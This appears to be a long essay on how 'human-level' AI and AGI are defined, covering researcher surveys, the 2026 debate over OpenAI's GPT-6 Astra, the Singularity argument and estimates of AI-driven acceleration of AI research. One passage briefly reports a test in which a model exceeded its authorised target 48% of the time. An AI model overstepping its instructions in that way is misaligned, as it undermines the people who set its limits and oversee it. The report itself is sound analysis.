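A machine like the one in the table has a jagged capability profile, meaning it scores far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* gives a real example. Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but a leading model read an analogue clock correctly only 50.1% of the time.

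One could object that such a machine has no level at all. Norway has more land than Bangladesh but far fewer people, so which country is bigger overall depends on how much weight we give to area and population. Similarly, any single level for a jagged machine partly reflects the tester's preferences.

This is a strong objection to averages, but not to every rule. India is bigger than Bangladesh in both area and population, so nobody has to weigh area against population to compare them. Similarly, once the tester has fixed the comparator and the tasks, "at least as good as the comparator at every task" and "worse at every task" are both well defined, however jagged the profile is. Jaggedness leaves a wide range of cases between these two, where the question has no answer until someone chooses a rule.

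A drawback of the strict rule is that a machine may be far beyond people in most respects by the time it qualifies. AI Impacts (2014), a group that surveys AI researchers, notes that the first such machine might seem "very super-human" rather than human-level. It considers a looser standard, "competitive with a human", but finds it hard to define. A company may pay more for a microscope than for an employee, but that doesn't make the microscope intelligent. AI Impacts keeps the strict rule and warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine technically qualifies.

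Most people would not qualify either. If the standard were the median person at each task and the ten abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 would meet it in all ten. Human abilities correlate, so the true share is larger, but it shrinks as the list of tasks grows. MIRI observes that individual people, too, are poor or mediocre at most things and far above average at a few. The strict rule therefore describes a machine that could stand in for a typical person at any task on the list, rather than a typical person.

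### At what cost, and how fast?

AI Impacts distinguishes between human-level at any cost and human-level at human cost. A machine that could do everything a person does for $10 billion a year would meet only the first standard. AI Impacts thinks this standard is the relevant one for predicting how people will react to such a machine or whether it might acquire resources illegally. The second standard matters more for jobs and economic growth, since few employers would replace a worker with something that costs 100,000 times as much.

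A rough calculation suggests how far apart the two dates could be. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms reduce the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold each year. If the reduction were exactly fourfold, a machine's cost would fall from $10 billion a year to $100,000 in a little over eight years. A machine that cost ten times as much as a worker would match the worker's cost in less than two. These trends may slow down or speed up, and Genewein and colleagues call their estimate conservative.

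A machine may also be cheap but slow. One that takes a month to do an hour's work could still be useful for proving theorems, but not for answering emergency calls. And there may be no single price at which a machine matches a person, since the models in METR's cost comparison were cheaper than people only for small improvements.

Cost is hard to separate from quality. AI Impacts imagines machines that replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts at a much lower price. If we don't count these machines as human-level, machines could take over every job without human-level AI ever existing. If we do, we need a limit on how much worse the haircut can be. Customers already prefer the products of many ordinary machines to those made by people, so customer preference isn't a useful test of whether a machine is human-level.

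### What the choices do to forecasts

AI Impacts has to make most of these choices when it surveys researchers. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone uses them for it. The definition sets the range of tasks and a limit on cost, but it doesn't specify whether "human workers" means typical workers or the best ones.

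AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to take over every occupation. The table gives the year by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance of each milestone.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The latest figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026. The earlier dates for occupations come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND.

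The gap is strange, because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every occupation, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first. AI Impacts says the two questions always get very different answers. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why, although differences in definition and wording probably contribute.

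Sarma and colleagues suggest that the later date involves economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation doesn't fit the question very well, since an occupation can be automatable before anyone automates it. Perhaps respondents think of short, separate tasks when they read "task", and of years of connected work when they read "occupation". If so, the gap may partly reflect doubts that machines can execute long plans. A newspaper could truthfully report either 2042 or 2098 as the year when AI researchers expect machines to match people.

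Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same definition in different ways can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that much of the data from a 2019 survey is hard to compare with the other surveys because another team altered the definition of high-level machine intelligence for it.

The choice of respondents is another source of uncertainty. The 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), included 2,778 researchers. For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses, received replies from about 10% and analysed 1,580 replies. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts warns that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where it finds respondents. The answers also predate every model released in 2025 and 2026.

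Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, avoids much of the vagueness by listing specific tests that a single system has to pass. Its weaker standard includes a Turing test, school mathematics and a video game. Its stronger one includes a longer Turing test, exam questions in many subjects, programming problems and assembling a model car. For the exam questions, the system needs both a high average and a minimum score in every subject. In July 2026, the site's forecast dates for a system meeting these standards were August 2028 for the weaker one and October 2032 for the stronger one.

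These two dates are only about four years apart, although one standard requires a robot and the other doesn't. But precise tests can be poor substitutes for what people want to know, as chess was, and a system could pass every test on the stronger list and still be unable to run a shop.

Better definitions would not end the disagreement about when AI will reach human level. Sarma and colleagues found that definitions explain some of it, but that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still often reach very different conclusions. These people disagree about how far present methods can go and how quickly progress will continue, and no choice of comparator or tasks can settle those questions.

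## Has human level been reached? Why the answers differ

In 2026 people disagreed not only about when AI would reach human level, but about whether it already had. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) said it had in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. Critics judging largely the same models said it hadn't, or that the question had no single answer.

### The case for yes

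Four researchers in philosophy, linguistics and machine learning wrote the comment. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and then describe it as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth means ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within each. They explain "sufficient" through clear cases. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that people have general intelligence, a pocket calculator lacks it, and any exact threshold is arbitrary.

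They compare a system with a single person. Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, reports that they don't require a system to be perfect, master every field, work like a brain or surpass people. Chen's reason is that no individual knows everything or can solve every problem.

They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation, the expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. They conclude that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that few people reach the third. Johnson adds that in a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, which was more often than they identified the real people as human.

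All this evidence concerns behaviour. The authors reply that we don't look inside other people's heads either, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. That is true, but we can infer more from a person's good exam result than from a machine's, because we know which other abilities usually go with it in people. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues similarly in a comment on Daily Nous that a glance is enough to recognise fruit in a shop, but not if you know that somebody has been making convincing imitations.

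The authors also answer several objections:

- **Models have no bodies.** The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this didn't make him less intelligent.
- **Models don't set their own goals.** The authors agree, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering every question accurately and only when asked.
- **Models need far more data than children.** A chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took a single year.
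- **Models make things up.** People also have false memories and assert them confidently.

According to the first three answers, models differ from people, but the difference doesn't matter for intelligence. The chess answer depends on intelligence being a level of skill, which Chollet denies, so it won't persuade anyone who agrees with him. The answer about false memories is weaker. A commenter on Daily Nous points out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge ends, while a language model's mistakes are much harder to predict.

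### Feser's reply

The philosopher Edward Feser replied on his own site within days. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Feser, 2026), he makes three complaints about the definition and one about AI itself.

He first objects that the definition is circular, because if a "cognitive" task is one that requires intelligence, defining intelligence as the ability to do cognitive tasks explains nothing. This is a fair criticism of the informal definition taken alone. But a commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) quotes the authors as working from cases, from Einstein to aliens, "rather than stipulating a definition". This method isn't circular, since people learn many words from examples, but it helps little with unclear cases. For instance, the philosopher Daniel Story asks on Daily Nous why controlling one's body doesn't count among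 the things a human can do, and the examples don't settle that question.

The three-part definition avoids the circle, because an observer can check for each part without first deciding whether a system is intelligent.

Feser also thinks the definition is too broad. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to rule out pyrite (fool's gold). Similarly, a definition based on performance can't show that a machine is intelligent rather than a good imitation. Block's table of replies supports Feser's point, since it would perform well without working anything out. The three-part definition is open to the same objection unless solving a problem means working out the answer, not just returning a correct one.

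But pyrite is easy to tell from gold, because it is much lighter and shatters under a hammer. Feser doesn't name any task that a sufficiently good imitation of intelligence would fail, and a commenter on his site asks him for one. Without such a task, calling a machine an imitation doesn't change what we should expect it to do.

His third complaint is that the definition misses the essence of intelligence. Water's clearness results from its chemical composition but isn't what makes it water. Similarly, he says, skill at mathematics or science results from intelligence, which consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. He points out that immaturity or brain damage can prevent an intelligent being from showing these skills. Another commenter replies that they can prevent logical reasoning too, and so doubts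 that the idea of an essence explains which abilities can be blocked.

A working definition doesn't have to state an essence. People identified water successfully for thousands of years before chemistry. Feser mentions heavy water, which looks like ordinary water but has a different composition. His example is stronger than he makes it, because animals that drink almost nothing but heavy water eventually die. A hidden difference may therefore matter in conditions that nobody has tested, and this applies to the three-part definition as much as to breadth and depth.

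Finally, Feser argues that AI only simulates intelligence. He compares it to a stage magician's trick, which isn't magic, however good it is, because the magician uses ordinary methods. In his view, a program responds to the physical form of a word such as "love" and never to its meaning, so a better program is only a more convincing simulation.

The comparison with a magic trick doesn't work for many tasks, because a program that writes a correct proof has produced a real proof, while a magician only seems to saw a woman in half. Feser could accept this and still deny that the program understood the proof. His charge is therefore about understanding, and even if he is right, a machine could still analyse, solve and execute as well as a person. He also needs to explain why his argument doesn't apply to people, who, as one commenter on his site observes, also learn language through physical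 signals.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, makes a different argument from mechanism. Vannacci says that word prediction already explains what language models do, so establishing AGI would require behaviour that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain. This test seems too strict, since a machine would fail it simply because its builders understood it completely. Knowing how developers train a model also doesn't explain why it gets a particular proof right. Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, says of the builders' success that "we do not understand why we were successful".

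### Strange intelligence

Answering either yes or no suggests that intelligence lies on a single scale, running from below human level to above it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny this in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because there are so many kinds of goals and environments, and no natural way to weight them, they think any single scale would be arbitrary. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) reaches a similar view, calling human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and answering the comment's question with both yes and no.

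Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities and failures in ways that people don't, sometimes within the same field. A commenter on Leiter Reports gives an example from the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum and label some of its body parts. The models drew the animal well but placed the labels more or less at random, so "ear" might point to a foot. Few people who could draw the possum that well would mislabel it this way.

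They conclude that testers shouldn't judge a system's general intelligence from one kind of task. Neither a high IQ test score nor a bizarre mistake shows whether a model has broad abilities. People, for example, fall for optical illusions but are still considered intelligent.

Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no change, yet an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, gives it the wrong label. Some critics conclude that the program never learned what the objects were. But Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that such programs respond consistently to features of the data that people can't see. One interpretation is that the program makes the mistake because it uses a different method from people.

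This is good advice about a single result, but it shouldn't be used to excuse every failure. If a model mislabels possums and misreads clocks and maps, a tester has learned something about its spatial reasoning. A program may also be intelligent in some strange way and still be useless for a practical task, such as sorting fruit if it mistakes a strawberry for a poodle.

The advice may also be too cautious about successes. Krakauer found correlations between AI benchmarks, so a high score on one helps predict scores on the others. But his main benchmarks are little help in predicting how a model will label a possum.

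### One claim, six verdicts

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* shows how much a verdict can depend on the definition. It examines a claim typical of 2023 to 2025, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to assess this claim under five kinds of definition and a sixth position that rejects any single definition.

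| What the definition counts | Were the systems AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough | They beat educated adults on many tasks |
| Replacing human workers | Undecided | Nobody had shown that they could replace workers broadly |
| Level of performance and generality (Morris and colleagues) | No | They were at the lowest level, Emerging |
| The full range of human mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | They had serious gaps, especially in long-term memory |
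| Efficiency in learning new skills (Chollet) | No | The best 2025 competition entry solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles |
| Nothing, because no single definition will do | No verdict | The answer depends on which abilities people value |

The three-part definition belongs in the first row, and its verdict would also depend on the choice of problems.

Both the claim that AI has reached human level and Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, by which it has not, use a "well-educated adult" as the point of comparison. The claim only requires a system to beat this person at many separate tasks, while the definition requires it to match them in all ten abilities. Someone could easily mistake evidence that a system meets the weaker standard for proof that it meets the stronger one.

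A single author chose the definitions, wrote the claim and assigned the verdicts, and he acknowledges that nobody has independently tested his method. This is a limited concern because the verdicts mostly follow from the definitions. Some of the evidence is also out of date, which is a bigger problem. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 undermine the reason for Chollet's "no", but they don't establish a "yes" because nobody knows how much relevant knowledge Astra started with.

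Defenders of the claim can reply that the stricter definitions demand too much of a system that already does most of what an educated adult is paid to do. The paper answers that this is an argument for a different definition, and that defenders should present it as one. That seems right, because more test results can show whether a machine meets a standard but not which standard to use.

### What people said about Astra

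When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, its announcement highlighted the 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI also quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who called the model "a meaningful step change". According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the launch materials didn't formally claim AGI.

Its president, Greg Brockman, went further. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as saying that people may later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, notes that declaring an era is different from testing Astra for AGI and finding that it passed. Brockman's statement is also hard to test, because it predicts what people will say later.

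TNW reported that ARC Prize said it wasn't claiming AGI, because its games are much more orderly than the real world. Gary Marcus largely agreed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games, an approach he had long recommended. But he said the key question was how robust that ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

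Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. He also said that Astra had been trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's units, so he had a commercial interest. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that Huang gave no definition of AGI, and that Marcus accused him of muddying the debate by omitting one. Marcus's own standard was a list of ten criteria that he had drawn up with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that he estimated Astra might meet one or two of them.

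OpenAI's own definition requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work and to be "highly autonomous". Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests automating multi-step workflows. These figures don't show whether Astra outperforms people, because they come without human scores. In late October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still treated the question as open and noted that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional work.

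### Which disagreements are about words?

Two sides that disagree about whether a machine has reached human level can test the disagreement by each describing the machine without the words "intelligence", "AGI" and "human-level". If the descriptions match, they disagreed only about words.

The dispute over goals is mostly of this kind. On Daily Nous, Will Conner objects that general intelligence plausibly requires a system to form and pursue new goals. Chen and colleagues agree that language models don't form independent goals. Both could say that the models answer many difficult questions, but generally only when asked. The disputes over bodies and learning from few examples would shrink in the same way.

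In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, which they say originally meant flexible competence across many environments and tasks. They may be right about the history, but giving the two standards different names would end this part of the argument. They also cite Legg and Hutter's definition in support, which is awkward because that definition judges an agent only by its success, and they go on to argue that behaviour isn't enough.

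A dispute over what "AGI" means can have practical consequences. If a contract or law takes effect when AGI arrives, somebody has to decide what the term means in that document.

People would disagree about reliability whatever words they used. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical tests in which models became unstable after minor changes to the questions but stayed accurate when key information was missing, which suggests that they weren't relying on that information. People make mistakes too, so the comparison should rest on how often people and models make them, how serious they are and whether anyone can predict them, all of which testers can measure.

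In another of their examples, models and people judged whether news sources were trustworthy. The models often gave the same final ratings as people, but they remained confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while people hesitated. Because this is a difference in behaviour, researchers could check whether newer models share it. The studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and results can change quickly. OpenAI tested whether its models overstep their instructions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Yet Live Science reports that OpenAI later abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

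The dispute over whether models can handle new situations is also factual, once the parties say what counts as new. Quattrociocchi and colleagues described the models of the time as brittle outside curated tests. Astra's success in unfamiliar games is evidence that this description doesn't apply to it, but only in games with fixed rules. Marcus's prediction about open-ended tasks is testable.

Disagreements about whether machines "understand" concern several different things. Chen and colleagues say that to have a model of the world, a machine needs only to be able to say what would happen if things were different, which testers can check by asking it. Whether it also contains an internal representation of the things it describes is a question about how it works, and a commenter on Leiter Reports cites studies with evidence on both sides.

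Neither kind of research would settle Feser's objection. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the case that human level has been reached to functionalism, roughly the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever the system is made of. Even if a functionalist and Feser agreed about every answer a machine gives and every calculation inside it, the functionalist could regard the right abilities and internal workings as understanding, while Feser would still see a simulation.

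## What the Singularity argument needs from a human-level threshold

The Singularity argument depends on whether machines can design better machines, and on how good they must be at it before growth in their ability becomes self-sustaining. This is narrower than the dispute over Astra, which was about how much one machine could do. The level required needn't be human level. Chalmers points out that a system far below people overall would be enough if it could improve itself, because its improved versions would eventually pass human level. He adds that people are the clearest candidates for starting the process, and that it isn't obvious that anything less intelligent could.

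Human-level intelligence matters to the Singularity argument mainly because the chain of machines begins with one that is more intelligent than its builders, and those builders will be people.

### The argument without "intelligence"

Chalmers' second version of the argument replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is any ability that lets a system build systems with more of that ability. He suggests programming, since a better programmer may be able to write a program that is even better at programming. H is a capacity we care about, such as the ability to do science or create weapons. If G keeps growing, and enough extra G always brings some extra H, then H will grow too.

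Each generation of systems can build one with more G if two conditions hold. First, the original designers must be able to build a system with more G than they have. Second, if one system has more G than another, the best system it can build must exceed the best the other can build by at least the same ratio. Suppose human programmers score 100 and can build a program that scores 110. By the second condition, that program can build one that scores at least 121, which can build one that scores at least 133, and so on. At this minimum rate, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

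This version doesn't require anyone to define intelligence or show that it is a single thing, so the dispute over whether *g* is a cause or a summary no longer matters. A machine could start the process even if it misreads clocks. But proponents of this version still have to show three things.

Someone has to show that such a capacity exists. Programming may not be enough, because designing a better AI system also takes judgement about which experiments are worth running.

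The gains also mustn't shrink. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle. If a 10% improvement leads to a 5% improvement, then 2.5%, and so on, the programs in the example will keep improving forever without reaching a score of 122.

The growing capacity also has to correlate with something that matters. A program might become superb at writing programs without getting any better at medicine or diplomacy. Chalmers answers that it could still build other systems that are good at them. This reduces how much correlation the argument needs, but he accepts that nobody knows how strong the correlations would be in machines. Krakauer's finding that AI models' scores correlate across benchmarks is mild evidence for such correlations, though his main benchmarks cover only academic subjects and programming.

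### Is human intelligence a tipping point?

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expects machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubts that runaway growth will follow. He objects that human intelligence covers a range on a spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human, and that nobody has said which part of the human range counts, such as the average person or the cleverest who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin showed that people are less special than they had thought, and Walsh sees no reason to expect our intelligence to be special either. He allows that a tipping point may exist somewhere else.

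The usual reply is that people are the only creatures that can design new intelligence. Walsh answers that this assumes the conclusion, because we don't yet know that people can design a machine capable of starting a Singularity. He is right that the reply doesn't prove there will be one. But it does suggest that the tipping point is the level at which a machine can do AI research as well as the people who now do it. This is a level of skill in one occupation, and most people are far below it.

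A program that matches a human researcher matters because it is easy to copy. Training an engineer gives a company one more engineer, but a company with an equally capable program can run as many copies as its computers allow. It can then expand its research capacity by adding computing power.

Walsh also distinguishes being good at a task from being able to get better at it. A system that learns to recognise speech doesn't improve its learning algorithm by doing so. In 2016, he could say that people had made every improvement to deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. AI now contributes to that work, so this part of his case is out of date. The distinction still holds, and it is a good reason to measure AI research ability directly instead of inferring it from exam scores.

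### More speed and more intelligence

Some versions of the argument rely on speed. Chalmers quotes a 1996 calculation in which Yudkowsky supposes that computing speed doubles after every two years of research. Once machines as capable as people do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point speed would be infinite if physics allowed it.

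Thinking faster isn't the same as being more intelligent. Walsh, borrowing an example from Vinge, says a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a society of simulated people whose computers keep getting faster. If everything in their world speeds up equally, they notice no change, except that the world outside seems to slow down. Outsiders soon find the activity too fast to follow. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable from inside or outside the simulation.

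If a machine speeds up but its surroundings don't, it has more time to think about each observation. Hutter expects its decisions to improve as a result, though perhaps only up to a limit. A chess player will usually play better with an hour for each move than with a minute, but a year for each move might be little better than a week.

Speed alone might be enough for practical purposes. Machines that did a century of ordinary research in a year would transform the world even if none was cleverer than a person. Chalmers similarly says that a limited gain in intelligence with a large gain in speed would have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. But faster thinking doesn't shorten a three-month experiment.

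### How much room is there above people?

The Singularity argument also needs room for intelligence, as distinct from speed, to grow beyond human level. Rosenbloom treats intelligence as an ideal that real systems only approximate, and a superhuman system would come closer to it than people do. He defines the Singularity as a series of machines in which each improves on the last by a percentage that never falls, and he doubts there is room above human level for more than a few steps. If people were 60% of the way to the ideal, for instance, there would be room for five successive improvements of 10% but not for a sixth.

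Hutter uses noughts and crosses as an example of a ceiling. The best strategy never loses, so nothing can play more intelligently, however fast it thinks. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it would take far more computing than anyone has. Universal intelligence also has a maximum, the score of AIXI. Hutter says that this maximum, taken at face value, makes an intelligence explosion impossible.

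Hutter and Chalmers both think people are unlikely to be close to the upper limit of intelligence. Chalmers says it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach an upper bound so recently. Hutter sees no good argument that we are near the top but admits he can't rule it out.

A low ceiling might matter less than Rosenbloom's definition implies. Raising an agent's reliability per step from 99% to 99.9% is an improvement of less than 1%, but it more than doubles the agent's chance of completing 100 steps without an error. Hutter also suggests that a tiny advantage near the top of the scale might decide which agent survives, though he calls his analogy to split-second differences in sport weak.

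### Would the growth last?

Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes the assumption that rapid growth would continue long enough to leave people far behind. Many things grow quickly and then stop. For example, a well-known model from 1960 implied that, if trends continued, the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but Thorstad cites a projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

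Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that its supporters haven't provided any. To show that gains wouldn't shrink, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He says their design abilities differed only slightly, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries remained. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could restate the example in terms of design ability alone, as his version with G allows, but Turing's computer had little or no design ability. Thorstad seems to be right that the example supports very little.

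He also gives several reasons to expect growth to slow down:

- **Good ideas become harder to find.** In the 1950s, US regulators approved over 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one.
- **One slow part holds up the rest.** If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and the remaining tenth can't, the whole can never go more than ten times as fast.
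- **Physical limits get in the way.** Packing more transistors into a chip produces more heat, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across.
- **Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Moore's law, one of his examples of ideas becoming harder to find, is less damaging to the Singularity argument than it looks. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so engineers kept up this pace only by greatly increasing their efforts. That period contains about 21 doublings, so each one took roughly 14% more effort than the one before. If each doubling had also increased the available research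 effort by more than 14%, progress would have sped up. For example, after a doubling that took 24 months, the next would take 21 months with 30% more effort, or 26 months with only 5% more.

Better chips didn't automatically increase research effort by that much, because people still had to do the research. If machines can do it, doubling the computing power can double the number of researchers. Thorstad is right that machines would also face the shortage of easy ideas, since it comes from the problem rather than the researcher, but enough of them might overcome it. He acknowledges that some supporters of the Singularity already include falling research productivity in their models.

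His point about bottlenecks is therefore more serious. Doubling the number of machine researchers won't double their output if they have to queue for the same computers to run experiments, or wait for somebody to build a chip factory.

The evidence that intelligence lags behind computing power depends partly on the choice of scale. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in computing brought only steady gains in chess and Go ratings. But a 400-point lead in chess means odds of about ten to one at any level of play, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Walsh and Chalmers acknowledge that growth can be exponential on one scale and not on another. Chalmers wants a scale that fits our intuitive judgements of intelligence, but we have few intuitions about minds far beyond ours.

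### Does anything change at human level?

Under the three-part definition, whether a human-level machine is enough for the Singularity argument depends on which humans it is compared with and on what task. A machine that analyses, solves and executes as well as an average adult is not enough, because an average adult can't do AI research.

Reaching human level does matter if machines are compared with a research team doing AI research. Suppose that people do a tenth of the work, such as deciding which experiments are worthwhile, and machines do the rest almost instantly. Research can then go at most ten times as fast as when people did everything. If the human share falls to 5%, the limit rises to 20 times, and at 1% it is 100 times. Once machines can do all of the work as well as people, human labour no longer limits the speed, although computing and factories still do. The machines' lowest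 score is therefore the one that matters here, and human level is more the end of an increasingly steep rise than a sudden jump.

A psychometric definition fits the argument badly. Chalmers' second condition compares ratios, so we would need to know what it means for one system to be 10% more intelligent than another. IQ scores are ranks, so they have no such ratios, and an IQ of 100 doesn't mark any change in the ability to do AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues' score does have a fixed human level, but reaching it doesn't show whether a machine can do AI research.

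Universal intelligence scores run from 0 to 1, so they can be compared as ratios. But nobody knows where humans fall on this scale. Complex environments also carry so little weight that a machine could go from useless to brilliant at AI research while its score hardly changed. No score, human-level or otherwise, indicates that growth is about to become self-reinforcing.

### Thresholds defined by effect

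Some writers prefer to drop "human level" and define a threshold by what happens when machines cross it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses "transformative AI" for AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, as the Industrial Revolution did. He considers one kind especially important, a system or collection of systems that can automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Such a system would not need to compose music or run a shop, so it may fall well short of AGI.

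An automated AI researcher is a narrower threshold than human-level intelligence and closer to what the Singularity argument requires. OpenAI aims to have one by March 2028. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold based on the effect on AI progress, a "dramatic acceleration".

These thresholds avoid arguments about what intelligence is and which humans to use for comparison, but they have drawbacks. An effect arrives too late to serve as a warning, so anyone who wants time to prepare still needs to measure abilities. An effect can also have several causes. A company, for example, may speed up because it hired more people or bought more chips. And a machine that could transform research will have no effect if nobody uses it. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to a Singularity is that people or machines will choose not to build successors.

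### Measuring the automation of AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research its own model, Claude, "leads". The figure was 26% for August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February by Anthropic's account. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a model that overrated Claude's contribution would have inflated the result.

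The share of the work an AI does also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude had finished its 26% instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, Anthropic's research would have gone only about 35% faster.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave an outside estimate of the speed, based on internal data and interviews with staff over about 11 weeks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence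 interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed around 80% of it to AI use, though it considered this number very uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people remained in control and used the models largely as assistants. This fits the arithmetic above, because Claude led too small a share of the work in August for that share alone to double the pace.

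Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, where those using its most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. Even if the answers were accurate, projects might only be moving twice as fast overall. If staff work used to take 55% of a project's time and waiting for experiments took the other 45%, making the staff 12 times as fast would cut the total time by about half.

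The pace therefore seems to have roughly doubled before machines could do everything that researchers do. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. If both findings are right, a forecaster who waited for human-level AI researchers would have missed the start of the acceleration.

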